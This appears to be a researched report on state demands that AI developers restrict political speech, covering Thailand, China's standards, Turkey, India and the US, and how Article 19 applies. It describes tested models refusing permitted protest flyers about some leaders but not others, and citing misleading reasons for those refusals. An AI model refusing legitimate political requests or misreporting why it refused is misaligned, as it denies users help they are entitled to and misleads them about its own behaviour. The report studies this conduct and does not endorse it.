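# Human-rights principles for AI developers facing state demands to restrict political speech

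## What is at stake when a state tells an AI developer to restrict political speech?

In March 2026, a tester asked Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to make a flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand. The model declined, citing lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. The request came from an Australian internet address, and the computers handling such requests were mainly in the United States.

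The exchange comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Under Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code, anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir or the regent faces three to fifteen years in prison, according to the English wording in JURIST's *UN experts condemn Thailand for using lèse-majesté laws against pro-democracy activists*. FIDH (2026), an international federation of human-rights groups, counted 210 convictions in 253 judgments under the law between March 2022 and March 2026. One lawyer, Arnon Nampa, has received prison terms totaling more than thirty years from eleven convictions over speeches and online posts. Anthropic's Claude declined to write a pamphlet against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader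 but would write one against Donald Trump or King Charles III, according to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

The Oversight Board did not establish that Thailand had asked Google for this refusal. It examined only the models' outputs, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence of the real cause. But governments do press developers for results like this. A state demand to change a model's output may be a law, a licence condition, an order, a contract term or informal pressure. Political speech here means expression about government, leaders, parties, public policy or protest.

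If a developer complies, the person who wants the flyer loses help with a form of expression that international law strongly protects. People in other countries who use the same model may lose it too, because of a law their own parliament never passed. A developer that refuses may lose a market. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) reports that in July 2023 Chinese authorities ordered two sites to stop operating because they offered generative AI without meeting the legal requirements. Governments also have a stake, because a state that regulates newspapers and broadcasters on its territory will expect to regulate a chatbot there, whatever outsiders think of the particular rule.

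### How a language model is made and served

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Nobody sets these weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, describes the stages in which developers produce them.

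The developer first collects and cleans a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the first and most expensive training stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights each time the model predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but not yet how to behave like an assistant.

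Developers can teach a model to refuse requests during post-training, either by training it to imitate examples of good answers or by letting it answer freely and rewarding the answers that people, or another program, judge desirable. If the examples pair requests for bomb-making instructions with polite refusals, the model learns to refuse such requests, including ones worded in ways it has never seen. The same technique works for requests about a king. The resulting tendency is spread over a vast quantity of numbers, the model's weights, so there is no line of text forbidding flyers about monarchs that an engineer could find and delete. Any copy of the weights will have the same tendency.

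Before releasing a model in this state to the public, the developer turns it into a product by adding a chat window, web search, filters and standing instructions. ChatGPT, for instance, is the system around the model GPT-5.

The company that trains a model is its developer, and whoever offers a product that runs on it is a deployer. The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, notes that most developers also deploy. But a bank can also rent access to a developer's model to run a customer-service assistant, and a small software firm can do the same for a writing tool. Their customers may never learn whose model they are using.

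### Five places for a restriction

A developer may decide to meet a state demand or absorb a state's restriction without noticing. Either way, the restriction can enter through the training data, post-training, the system prompt, a filter, or limits on access by country. The result may look much the same to the user who does not get the flyer, but who can find the restriction and who can remove it depend a good deal on where it is.

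A developer can restrict a model's political speech by leaving documents on a banned subject out of the training data. It can also introduce a restriction without choosing to, by training the model on text that has already passed through state censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls this "censorship bias". Such text has been shaped by deletions, alterations and self-censorship, so the model may be less likely to reflect views that the censor routinely prohibits. Outsiders can hardly detect this kind of restriction, because they would have to notice what is missing from a collection that most developers do not publish. The developer can inspect the collection, but its size makes a full review impractical. To undo the restriction, the developer has to train the model further on fuller material or, at worst, repeat the pre-training.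 A deployer can supply some missing facts by connecting the model to a search engine, but this does not change what the model has learned.

Removing text from the training data is also an unreliable way to comply with a strict law. Ablove and colleagues point out that the data are too large for anyone to exclude every objectionable passage, and that a model can generate forbidden content that is not in the data, even in answer to a harmless question.

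In post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining or evading certain requests. The developer knows what it rewarded, but users see only the refusal, and the model's explanation may mislead them. The Oversight Board found models that refused to write a flyer criticising a leader, citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, but wrote the same flyer about leaders of freer countries. The developer can reverse the restriction with more post-training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. A deployer that only rents access is much less able to undo it, because its instructions may not override what the model learned.

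Restrictions introduced during training can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the evasions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, persist across languages and reappear in models distilled from it. According to the study, this suggests that the restriction was introduced during training and not only through the software around the model.

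A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Whoever runs the product can add or delete an instruction, such as an order to avoid discussing the royal family, and the change takes effect immediately without retraining. Users ordinarily cannot read the system prompt unless the company publishes it. A developer's instructions for its own chatbot do not normally apply to separate products that other deployers build on the model, because those deployers write their own.

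A **filter** is separate software that blocks or alters a request or an answer without changing the model. Ablove and colleagues looked for filters in five Chinese services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen). They put 80 potentially sensitive questions to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every test five times. They recorded both the traffic between the service and the browser and what appeared on the screen. Filters acted on users' questions, web search results and finished answers. They blocked questions very consistently, but answers much less so. In some cases, part or all of an answer appeared before an error message replaced it, so the service was removing text that the model had already generated.

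These services use filters because post-training makes refusals likely but not certain, and a provider that answers to a strict regulator wants a stronger guarantee. A user may notice a filter from an abrupt error message but cannot see the list of forbidden subjects or turn the filter off. The service's operator can do both, and some operators let their business customers turn the filter off.

The Oversight Board's testers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They turned off both services' optional content filters and instructed every model, in the system prompt, to "Follow the user's instructions exactly." The models still refused many requests. The most likely sources of these refusals are therefore the training data and post-training, though the Board does not claim to know which was responsible or whether any company intended the result.

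A company can restrict access to its service by country, using people's internet addresses, telephone numbers or means of payment. Chinese chatbots, for example, commonly ask for a telephone number at registration. Many accept only a few country codes, and some accept only mainland China's, where numbers are tied to identity cards. A company can also use this information to give users in one country a version with an additional filter, while everyone else gets the ordinary one. People who are shut out know it at once, but those who receive a filtered version may not realize it, and people abroad have little reason to suspect that another version exists. The company can reverse its decision immediately unless the state controls the connection. China's national firewall, for example, blocks many foreign sites whether or not their owners want to serve Chinese users.

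### Models that anyone can download

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer keeps the model's weights on its own computers and lets others send requests to it. Some developers instead publish the weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it on suitable machines without the developer's knowledge, and train it further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and notes that they spread across borders and are hard for any single developer to control.

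When a developer publishes a model, the downloaded weights include any restrictions the model learned from two of the five places, its training data and post-training. Restrictions in the other three, the system prompt, filter and country rules, stay with the developer's own service. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes restrictions in the serving software, which apply only to one provider's service, from restrictions in the weights, which carry over to every later copy and every product that runs on one. The developer cannot recall those copies. If it later regrets a restriction, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep running the old one.

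Open weights also let a competent deployer train a political restriction away. The same property worries people concerned with weapons and cybercrime, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Customers whose deployer has not removed the political restriction are no better off.

### Why a model is not a social network

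Governments have pressed internet companies over political speech for two decades, mostly about material that users had already written. Suppose someone designs the Thai flyer by hand and posts it on a social network, and the Thai government orders the network to remove it. The network can hide the post from users in Thailand and leave it visible everywhere else, which is called geo-blocking. A social network decides whether a user's post circulates on its site, but the flyer still exists, and its author can print it, send it to friends or post it on another site.

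A model's developer decides what the model will write or help with. If the model refuses to write a political flyer, it produces no text that could later be hidden or restored. The user can still write the flyer without help, so a refusal is not a ban on speech, and people who know the language well and have time may barely notice it. Others lose the help they wanted with drafting, translating or planning a meeting.

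Liu and colleagues identify three consequences of restricting a model rather than posts. The restriction applies to requests rather than to existing posts, so it applies again to every new phrasing a user tries. Refusals are also harder to observe, because researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked sees a refusal. Finally, the restriction affects everyday work such as organising and drafting, which the moderation of posts never did. The Oversight Board adds that, because companies and public bodies build products on developers' models, a refusal in the underlying model can carry over into all of those products.

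### The principles and the possible responses

Three sets of principles bear on what a developer should do. One is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that states negotiated at the United Nations and the General Assembly adopted in 1966. Article 19 binds the states that have joined the treaty. They may restrict expression only by law, for an aim listed in the article, and as far as is necessary and proportionate.

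John Ruggie wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. The principles cover both states and companies. They are not legally binding, but under them, every company should respect human rights, even where local law conflicts with those rights.

The founding companies of the Global Network Initiative developed its commitments with partners from civil society, investment and academia. The commitments are meant for technology companies that face government demands over expression and privacy, and they bind only companies that choose to join.

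A developer that receives a state demand has four main responses, some of which it can combine. It can keep the restriction out of the model's weights and put any limit it accepts in a system prompt or a filter. It can practise localised compliance, which means applying the restriction only to users in the country whose law requires it. It can tell users and the public what it filters and at whose request. Or it can leave the market or decline to enter it.

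## What do governments demand of AI developers, and in what legal form?

How a developer can respond to a state demand depends partly on the demand's legal form. A developer can read the text of a law and, in some countries, challenge it in court, but if a minister telephones the company, there may be nothing to challenge, and users may never learn of the call.

The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five types. "Hard" governance is binding law, including statutes, regulations and court orders. "Soft" governance consists of non-binding standards, guidelines and principles. Investment means public money for AI, or public efforts to steer private money into it. In procurement, a government sets conditions on what its own agencies buy. The last type covers diffuse and informal interventions, including "jawboning", in which officials threaten regulation or the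 loss of a benefit to make a company change its model.

Four of the five types have a documented case involving political speech. China and Turkey have used binding law, India issued an advisory, the United States has used federal procurement, and Missouri's attorney general has used informal pressure. For the fifth, investment, GNI's examples include public support for national language models in France, Switzerland and China, but none has a stated condition about political speech.

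### China's Interim Measures

Seven Chinese central government departments jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, either directly or by giving other companies' software access to a model. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

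Article 4 contains the main content duties. Providers and users must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of values promoted by the Communist Party, and must not generate content that Chinese law prohibits. The examples include incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. They also include content "harming the nation's image", a phrase broad enough to cover much ordinary criticism of a government. The article also covers discrimination, privacy, reputation and intellectual property, which many countries regulate.

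Article 9 holds the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so the law treats a chatbot's answer more like a newspaper article than a user's post on a social network. GNI describes this as strict liability, meaning the company can be liable without being at fault.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and report it to the authorities. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further.

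Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not define the quoted phrase, which could easily cover a general-purpose chatbot. GNI describes the system as licensing before deployment, although the text uses the term "filing". Inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how its workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

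Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious, and criminal prosecution is possible. For a service based abroad, the internet regulator can have other state bodies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service.

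AI providers in China cannot expect much help from the courts. Ge Chen, a legal scholar at Durham University, wrote the China chapter of a comparison of AI and speech law in six jurisdictions for the think tank The Future of Free Speech (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama et al., 2025). According to Chen, Chinese courts have no authority to apply the constitution's guarantee of free speech, and no Chinese judgment has ever weighed that guarantee against another interest. He also concludes that content rules, cybersecurity oversight and ideological control together effectively ban most foreign models, including ChatGPT.

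In the Interim Measures, the Chinese government places equal emphasis on development and security, promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and encourages companies to build new applications. But Chen regards the same framework as censorship in advance, because developers have to exclude politically sensitive material before any user asks a question. The two descriptions are compatible, since a state can promote an industry and still control the political content of its products.

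### How the Chinese standard turns these duties into tests

An instruction to protect the nation's image gives engineers little guidance. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, supplied the detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. Providers that file under the Interim Measures are supposed to assess their service against it and submit the assessment report. If a company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, head of safety assessment and the person responsible for legal matters must sign the report.

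This document became the basis for a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, although the drafters wrote it to support filing and testing. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies expected to comply helped write the tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both documents, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

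Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern the political and security content in Article 4, together with violence, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial misconduct, and seven the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A European regulator would recognize much of the list. But CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft companion standard on data labelling, includes a note that "safety" in the draft extends to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

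Before collecting training data from a website or other source, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which covers 29 of the 31 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must also repeat the check after collection and filter all the data before training. A provider that needs foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, but the standard gives no figure. The TC260 document also prohibited the use of any information that China blocks online, a rule that the 2025 standard does not repeat.

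The provider then tests the model with questions it has prepared. The main figures in the 2025 standard are these:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
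| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The main text of the 2025 standard sets the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The refusal rates, question bank sizes and training data pass marks are in an appendix "for Reference", although the refusal rates were requirements in the 2024 document. The main text still obliges providers to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and those that plainly invite illegal content, and to answer all others.

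The test of answers applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore cannot reach the 90% mark by filtering out bad answers afterwards. A system prompt might help, because it affects what the model writes. However, the standard suggests training the model further on examples labelled for safety, or using the test questions to improve it and then testing it again. Both methods put the restriction into the weights, so a developer that wants to keep political restrictions out of its weights would find it difficult to pass.

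Providers must also screen what users type, using keyword lists or other software, and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The reference appendix calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. If a model runs on a user's own phone or computer, the provider must include a module that checks the answers and keeps safety logs.

### The limit on refusing harmless questions

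The 5% limit on refusals is meant to stop a provider from passing the test of answers by training its model to refuse anything about Chinese politics. The bank of questions that the model should answer must include at least 20 on each of a list of subjects, including China's political system, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300 from this bank. In a sample of 300 from the bank of questions it should refuse, it must refuse at least 285.

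This limit does not protect criticism, because an answer about Chinese history can still fail the test of answers if it contains one of the 31 risks, including harm to the national image. The easiest way to pass both tests is to train the model to give accounts the authorities would accept. Users may be less likely to suspect a restriction when they receive such an account than when the model refuses to answer.

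The provider also writes the test questions. The standard sets the subjects and minimum numbers but does not list permitted and forbidden questions, so companies have to decide for themselves when criticism of a policy becomes harm to the nation's image. A cautious company can include only easy questions about Chinese politics in the bank of questions its model should answer, and still pass if the model refuses harder ones. The questions and keywords used to apply the rules are generally not public, though the rules themselves are.

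The 2025 standard also changes which users the tests affect. Its question banks must cover every language the service supports, with Chinese and English given as examples, whereas the 2024 document set no language requirement for them. A company that adds English to its Chinese service is expected to test its refusals in English too. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, but if the company offers the same model abroad, foreign users will get a model trained to pass these tests.

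In 2024, the TC260 document required companies building on another firm's model to use only one that its developer had filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard omits both this rule and an instruction to guide models towards "positive" content. But Article 17 of the Interim Measures still applies to any public service that could influence opinion.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

Turkish authorities acted against answers that a chatbot had already given. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public posts on Musk's social network, X. In July 2025, it gave vulgar answers about President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and the Prophet Muhammad. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, the answers followed an update that had reportedly relaxed Grok's safety filters.

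The Ankara prosecutor's office, acting on its own initiative, asked a criminal court to ban access to Grok content on X. The court agreed, and the order went to the telecommunications regulator. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities relied on laws that make such insults a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. Yaman Akdeniz, an internet law specialist at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. The government says the law on insulting the president is necessary to protect the dignity of the office. Critics say the authorities often use it against dissent.

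GNI lists Turkey among the countries that block some AI services entirely, but this order was narrower. The transport and infrastructure minister said that Turkey had not banned Grok entirely but would if necessary, and that it would discuss the matter with X. The court could block the answers like any other posts because they were already public. Reuters' account does not indicate that the court ordered xAI to retrain the model. But the minister's warning gave the company a reason to change Grok's future answers, including those in private chats, where there is no public post for a court to block.

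A broader order followed in September. The Freedom of Expression Association, a Turkish group that monitors online censorship, reported a ban on Grok's entire X account. Such a ban affects every answer Grok posts from the account, whatever the subject. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* gives the legal basis as Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which permits restrictions to protect national security and public order. The court's name was not public. The order had gone to internet providers, but X had not enforced it and people in Turkey could still reach the account on 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns*.

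### India's advisory, and pressure in Russia and Vietnam

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts described as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's criminal law and its rules for internet companies.

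On 1 March, his ministry issued an advisory to platforms. It asked them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to people in India, and to ensure that their models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. After technology companies criticised the advisory, the ministry replaced it on 15 March with a version that dropped the permission requirement but asked companies to warn users that such models might be unreliable.

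The advisory is a case of soft governance because it is not a law. But the ministry based it on existing rules for internet intermediaries, and a company that breaks those rules can lose its legal protection from liability for users' content. A company that received the first version would have had good reason to comply without waiting for a court to decide whether the ministry could require permission.

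Like China, Russia controls models' outputs according to its own definition of illegal content, and GNI notes that this includes requiring political and ideological alignment. Russia also blocks some AI services. Vietnam's government requires platforms to use AI to find and remove "toxic content" quickly. This requirement restricts what people post but does not by itself determine how a chatbot answers a question about Vietnam's leaders. However, a company that builds a tool to meet it needs a working definition of what the government considers toxic.

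### The United States as customer and critic

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma".

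Agencies must write the conditions into their contracts, and a supplier that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for taking its model out of service. Courts are involved only if there is a dispute. A supplier can meet part of the neutrality condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluation results, so a developer may be able to comply by explaining a judgment built into its model rather than removing it.

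There is a reasonable case for letting a government choose what it buys. Officials who use a model to summarise evidence need reliable summaries, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can keep selling to everyone else. But GNI points out that the order leaves unclear how anyone could define bias objectively or show that a model is free of it, and it reports concerns about freedom of expression. The order does not require developers to change the models they offer the public, but a developer that depends on federal contracts may do so anyway, because it seems safest and avoids the cost of maintaining two versions.

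Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, put pressure on AI developers without using a contract. In July 2025, he wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded information about how the companies trained their models and threatened to investigate them under consumer-protection law. Because the ranking was an opinion about a politician, his demand was close to a direct complaint about political speech. Members of Congress wrote to xAI about antisemitic and violent posts by Grok. GNI cites the two episodes as evidence of growing pressure from both parties.

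The Missouri letters and the letter from Congress were public, and the companies could answer them openly. The same threat made in a private meeting would put similar pressure on a developer, but outsiders would have no way to learn that the developer had changed the model in response.

### Who is addressed, and what happens if they refuse

| Demand | Who is addressed | Speech covered | Penalty | Court involved? | Public? |
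|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the mainland public; users also have duties | Subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image and other prohibited content | Warning, order to correct, suspension, possible prosecution | Not for regulators' penalties | Yes |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services | 31 risks, including the political content above | None of its own; failure may obstruct filing | No | The standard is public; companies' questions and keywords generally are not |
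| Turkey, July 2025 | The telecommunications regulator, to block posts by Grok | Insults to Erdogan, Atatürk and religious values | Blocked posts; up to four years in prison for the offence; threat of a total ban | Yes, a criminal court in Ankara | Yes |
| Turkey, September 2025 | Internet providers and X | Everything on Grok's X account | Blocked account | Yes, but its name was not public | A monitoring group reported it |
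| India, advisories of March 2024 | Platforms that offer AI models in India | Unlawful content, bias and threats to elections | Possible loss of protection from liability, or prosecution, under existing law | No | Yes |
| United States, executive order, July 2025 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Partisan or ideological judgments built into a model | Loss of the contract and removal costs | Only in a dispute | Yes |
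| Missouri, letters of July 2025 | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Chatbots' unfavourable rankings of Trump | Threat of an investigation | No | Yes |

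## When does international law allow political speech to be restricted?

A state demand can comply with domestic law and still breach Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paragraph 1 of the article protects the right to hold opinions without interference and allows no exceptions. Paragraph 2 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ..." in any medium. Paragraph 3 lets a state restrict expression if the restriction passes the three-part test.

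The Covenant sets out this test in a few lines, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains it in detail. The Committee's eighteen independent experts review how states comply with the Covenant and decide complaints from individuals against states that accept the procedure. A general comment interprets the Covenant but isn't part of it, so a government can dispute it. But no other body has the same standing to interpret the Covenant, and the Committee based much of this comment on complaints it had already decided.

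The Committee reads paragraph 2 broadly. It covers political discussion, canvassing and commentary on public affairs, whether online or in pamphlets, posters and banners, and includes speech that people find deeply offensive. It clearly covers a flyer against a king. Disputes over political speech are therefore usually about whether paragraph 3 permits the restriction.

### The three-part test

A restriction must be "provided by law", a requirement lawyers call legality. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the law must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It must not give officials "unfettered discretion", and it must make clear which expression they may restrict. The Committee does not accept religious or customary law as a basis for restrictions.

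Informal demands tend to fail the legality requirement. Missouri's attorney general, for instance, would struggle to show that developers could have known from consumer-protection law how a model may rank presidents. The Global Network Initiative likewise finds legality harder to satisfy when governments use soft governance or informal pressure.

Paragraph 3 also requires that a restriction protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. A state cannot add other aims, even ones that would justify limiting another right in the Covenant. The Committee interprets several of these aims narrowly. "Others" are people, as individuals or as members of a community such as a religious or ethnic group. National security does not justify withholding information of legitimate public interest that does not harm security, and in a case against South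 Korea, the Committee rejected it as a reason for restricting a statement supporting a strike. A state that restricts speech to protect morals must draw on more than one religious or philosophical tradition.

A law that restricts speech must be necessary, even if it is clear and has a permitted aim. The state must identify the precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. It must also show that the restriction is proportionate, meaning that it can achieve its purpose, that no less intrusive measure would do so, and that the harm to expression is not excessive. The Covenant places a particularly high value on debate about public figures, so restrictions on political speech are harder to justify than most.

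Two of the Committee's decisions show how it judges whether a restriction is necessary. Quebec had banned outdoor commercial signs in English to protect French. The Committee found the ban unnecessary because the province could have protected French without prohibiting another language. But it upheld a Canadian decision to move a teacher who had published attacks on Jews to a job outside the classroom. The school board was protecting Jewish children in its district, and the teacher still had a job.

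The state has to justify the restriction. In 2004, the UN Human Rights Committee found that South Korea had violated the painter Hak-Chul Shin's freedom of expression by convicting him under its national security law, because it had not explained what specific threat his painting posed. The Committee also refuses to allow states a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities to judge what their own society needs.

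These conditions are strict, but states can meet them. The Committee accepts that a state may protect voters from intimidation, restrict opinion polls immediately before an election, and in some circumstances regulate speech-making in a particular public place. By the same reasoning, an election authority could probably stop a chatbot from publishing new poll figures in the last days of a campaign, but it could not stop the chatbot from explaining why some people are calling for an election boycott, at least where voting is voluntary.

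The Covenant also allows a state to suspend parts of Article 19 during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The state may not suspend the right to hold opinions.

### Insults to heads of state and bans on whole systems

In paragraph 38 of the general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee states that all public figures, including heads of state and government, are legitimately subject to criticism and political opposition. It adds that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and that laws should not punish an insult more severely because of who the target is. The Committee "expresses concern" about laws on lèse-majesté, disrespect for authority and defamation of the head of state. It cites a 1994 decision about three public employees in Togo whom the authorities had detained for allegedly insulting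 the president.

The Committee does not declare every lèse-majesté law invalid, and it acknowledges that public figures also have rights under the Covenant. The barristers Amal Clooney and Webb conclude in *The Right to Insult in International Law* that international law gives insulting speech too little protection and that the three main treaties on speech give conflicting guidance. A government can therefore cite some legal material to defend its insult law, but it will have difficulty defending a prison term, which the Committee considers never appropriate for defamation.

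Paragraph 43 covers websites, blogs, search engines and any other electronic system for spreading information. The Committee wrote it eleven years before ChatGPT was released, but the description is broad enough to include chatbots. Restrictions should generally apply to specific content. The Committee considers "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems" incompatible with the Covenant, along with any ban on a system publishing material solely because it criticises the government or the political system the government supports.

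More recent statements apply the same rules to AI. In October 2025, the officials who monitor free expression for the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They said that restrictions responding to the risks of AI must pass the three-part test and must not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, repeated in June 2026 that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*.

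### Which states does the Covenant bind?

Vietnam joined the Covenant in 1982, Thailand in 1996 and Turkey in 2003, so Article 19 binds all three. It also binds India, Russia and the United States. A developer can therefore point to an obligation the government itself accepted. Joining does not guarantee compliance, however, and Thailand has continued to imprison people under Section 112.

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. As a signatory, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it is not yet bound by Article 19. Hong Kong is an exception because the Covenant applied there under British rule and China agreed that it would continue to apply. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have neither signed nor ratified the Covenant.

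These three governments are still subject to weaker standards. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any media. It allows laws to limit this freedom to protect the rights of others and to meet the requirements of "morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society", which are wider aims than the Covenant permits. The Declaration is not a treaty, and lawyers disagree about how much of it binds every state as customary law.

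*In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) identifies two newer commitments. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted by consensus in 2024, UN member states agreed not to restrict information in ways that are inconsistent with international law. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI requires limits on human rights to be lawful, legitimate and proportionate. Neither is a treaty, and the Compact's commitment depends on which international law already binds the state, so it adds little to the obligations of a government that has not joined the Covenant.

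For a developer, the host state's treaty status matters less. The Global Network Initiative explains that the UN Guiding Principles refer companies to the International Bill of Rights, which is made up of the Universal Declaration, this Covenant and its companion on economic and social rights. A company can therefore apply the same three-part test to a demand from Saudi Arabia as to one from Thailand. If the Saudi demand fails, the company can say that the demand falls below the standard the company has agreed to respect, though not that Saudi Arabia has broken the Covenant.

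### Does Article 19 protect what a model writes?

All of this assumes that the Covenant protects a chatbot's answers. The four monitors listed by the OSCE also affirmed in their joint declaration that AI cannot claim human rights. A government could therefore argue that controlling a model's output violates nobody's rights.

Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (*Journal of Free Speech Law*), answers this argument by focusing on the user's rights. Article 19 protects a person's right to seek and receive information of any kind, and a model's output is information. Someone who asks a chatbot about a protest and reads the answer is therefore exercising that right. If they share the output as part of their own speech, the right to impart information protects that too. On Aswad's argument, a government that restricts the output restricts a human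 being's expression and has to pass the three-part test, whether or not the model is a speaker.

The Covenant's drafting history supports a broad reading. *Toward an International Law of the Internet* (Land, 2013) quotes a French delegate who told the drafters in 1950 that no one could foresee the information media of a hundred years later. At a symposium held by The Future of Free Speech (2023), Joan Barata, a specialist in free-expression law, reached much the same conclusion as Aswad. He thought Article 19 most likely protects AI-generated content, because it covers information and ideas however people or machines create them, but he called the question unexplored territory.

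The most direct challenge comes from the debate over the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US constitution. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that a language model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users cannot have a free-speech right to receive it. They add that protecting model outputs would not serve the purposes of free speech, such as self-government and self-expression. If they are right, Aswad's argument that the right belongs to the listener rather than the machine fails, because there is no protected speech for the listener to hear.

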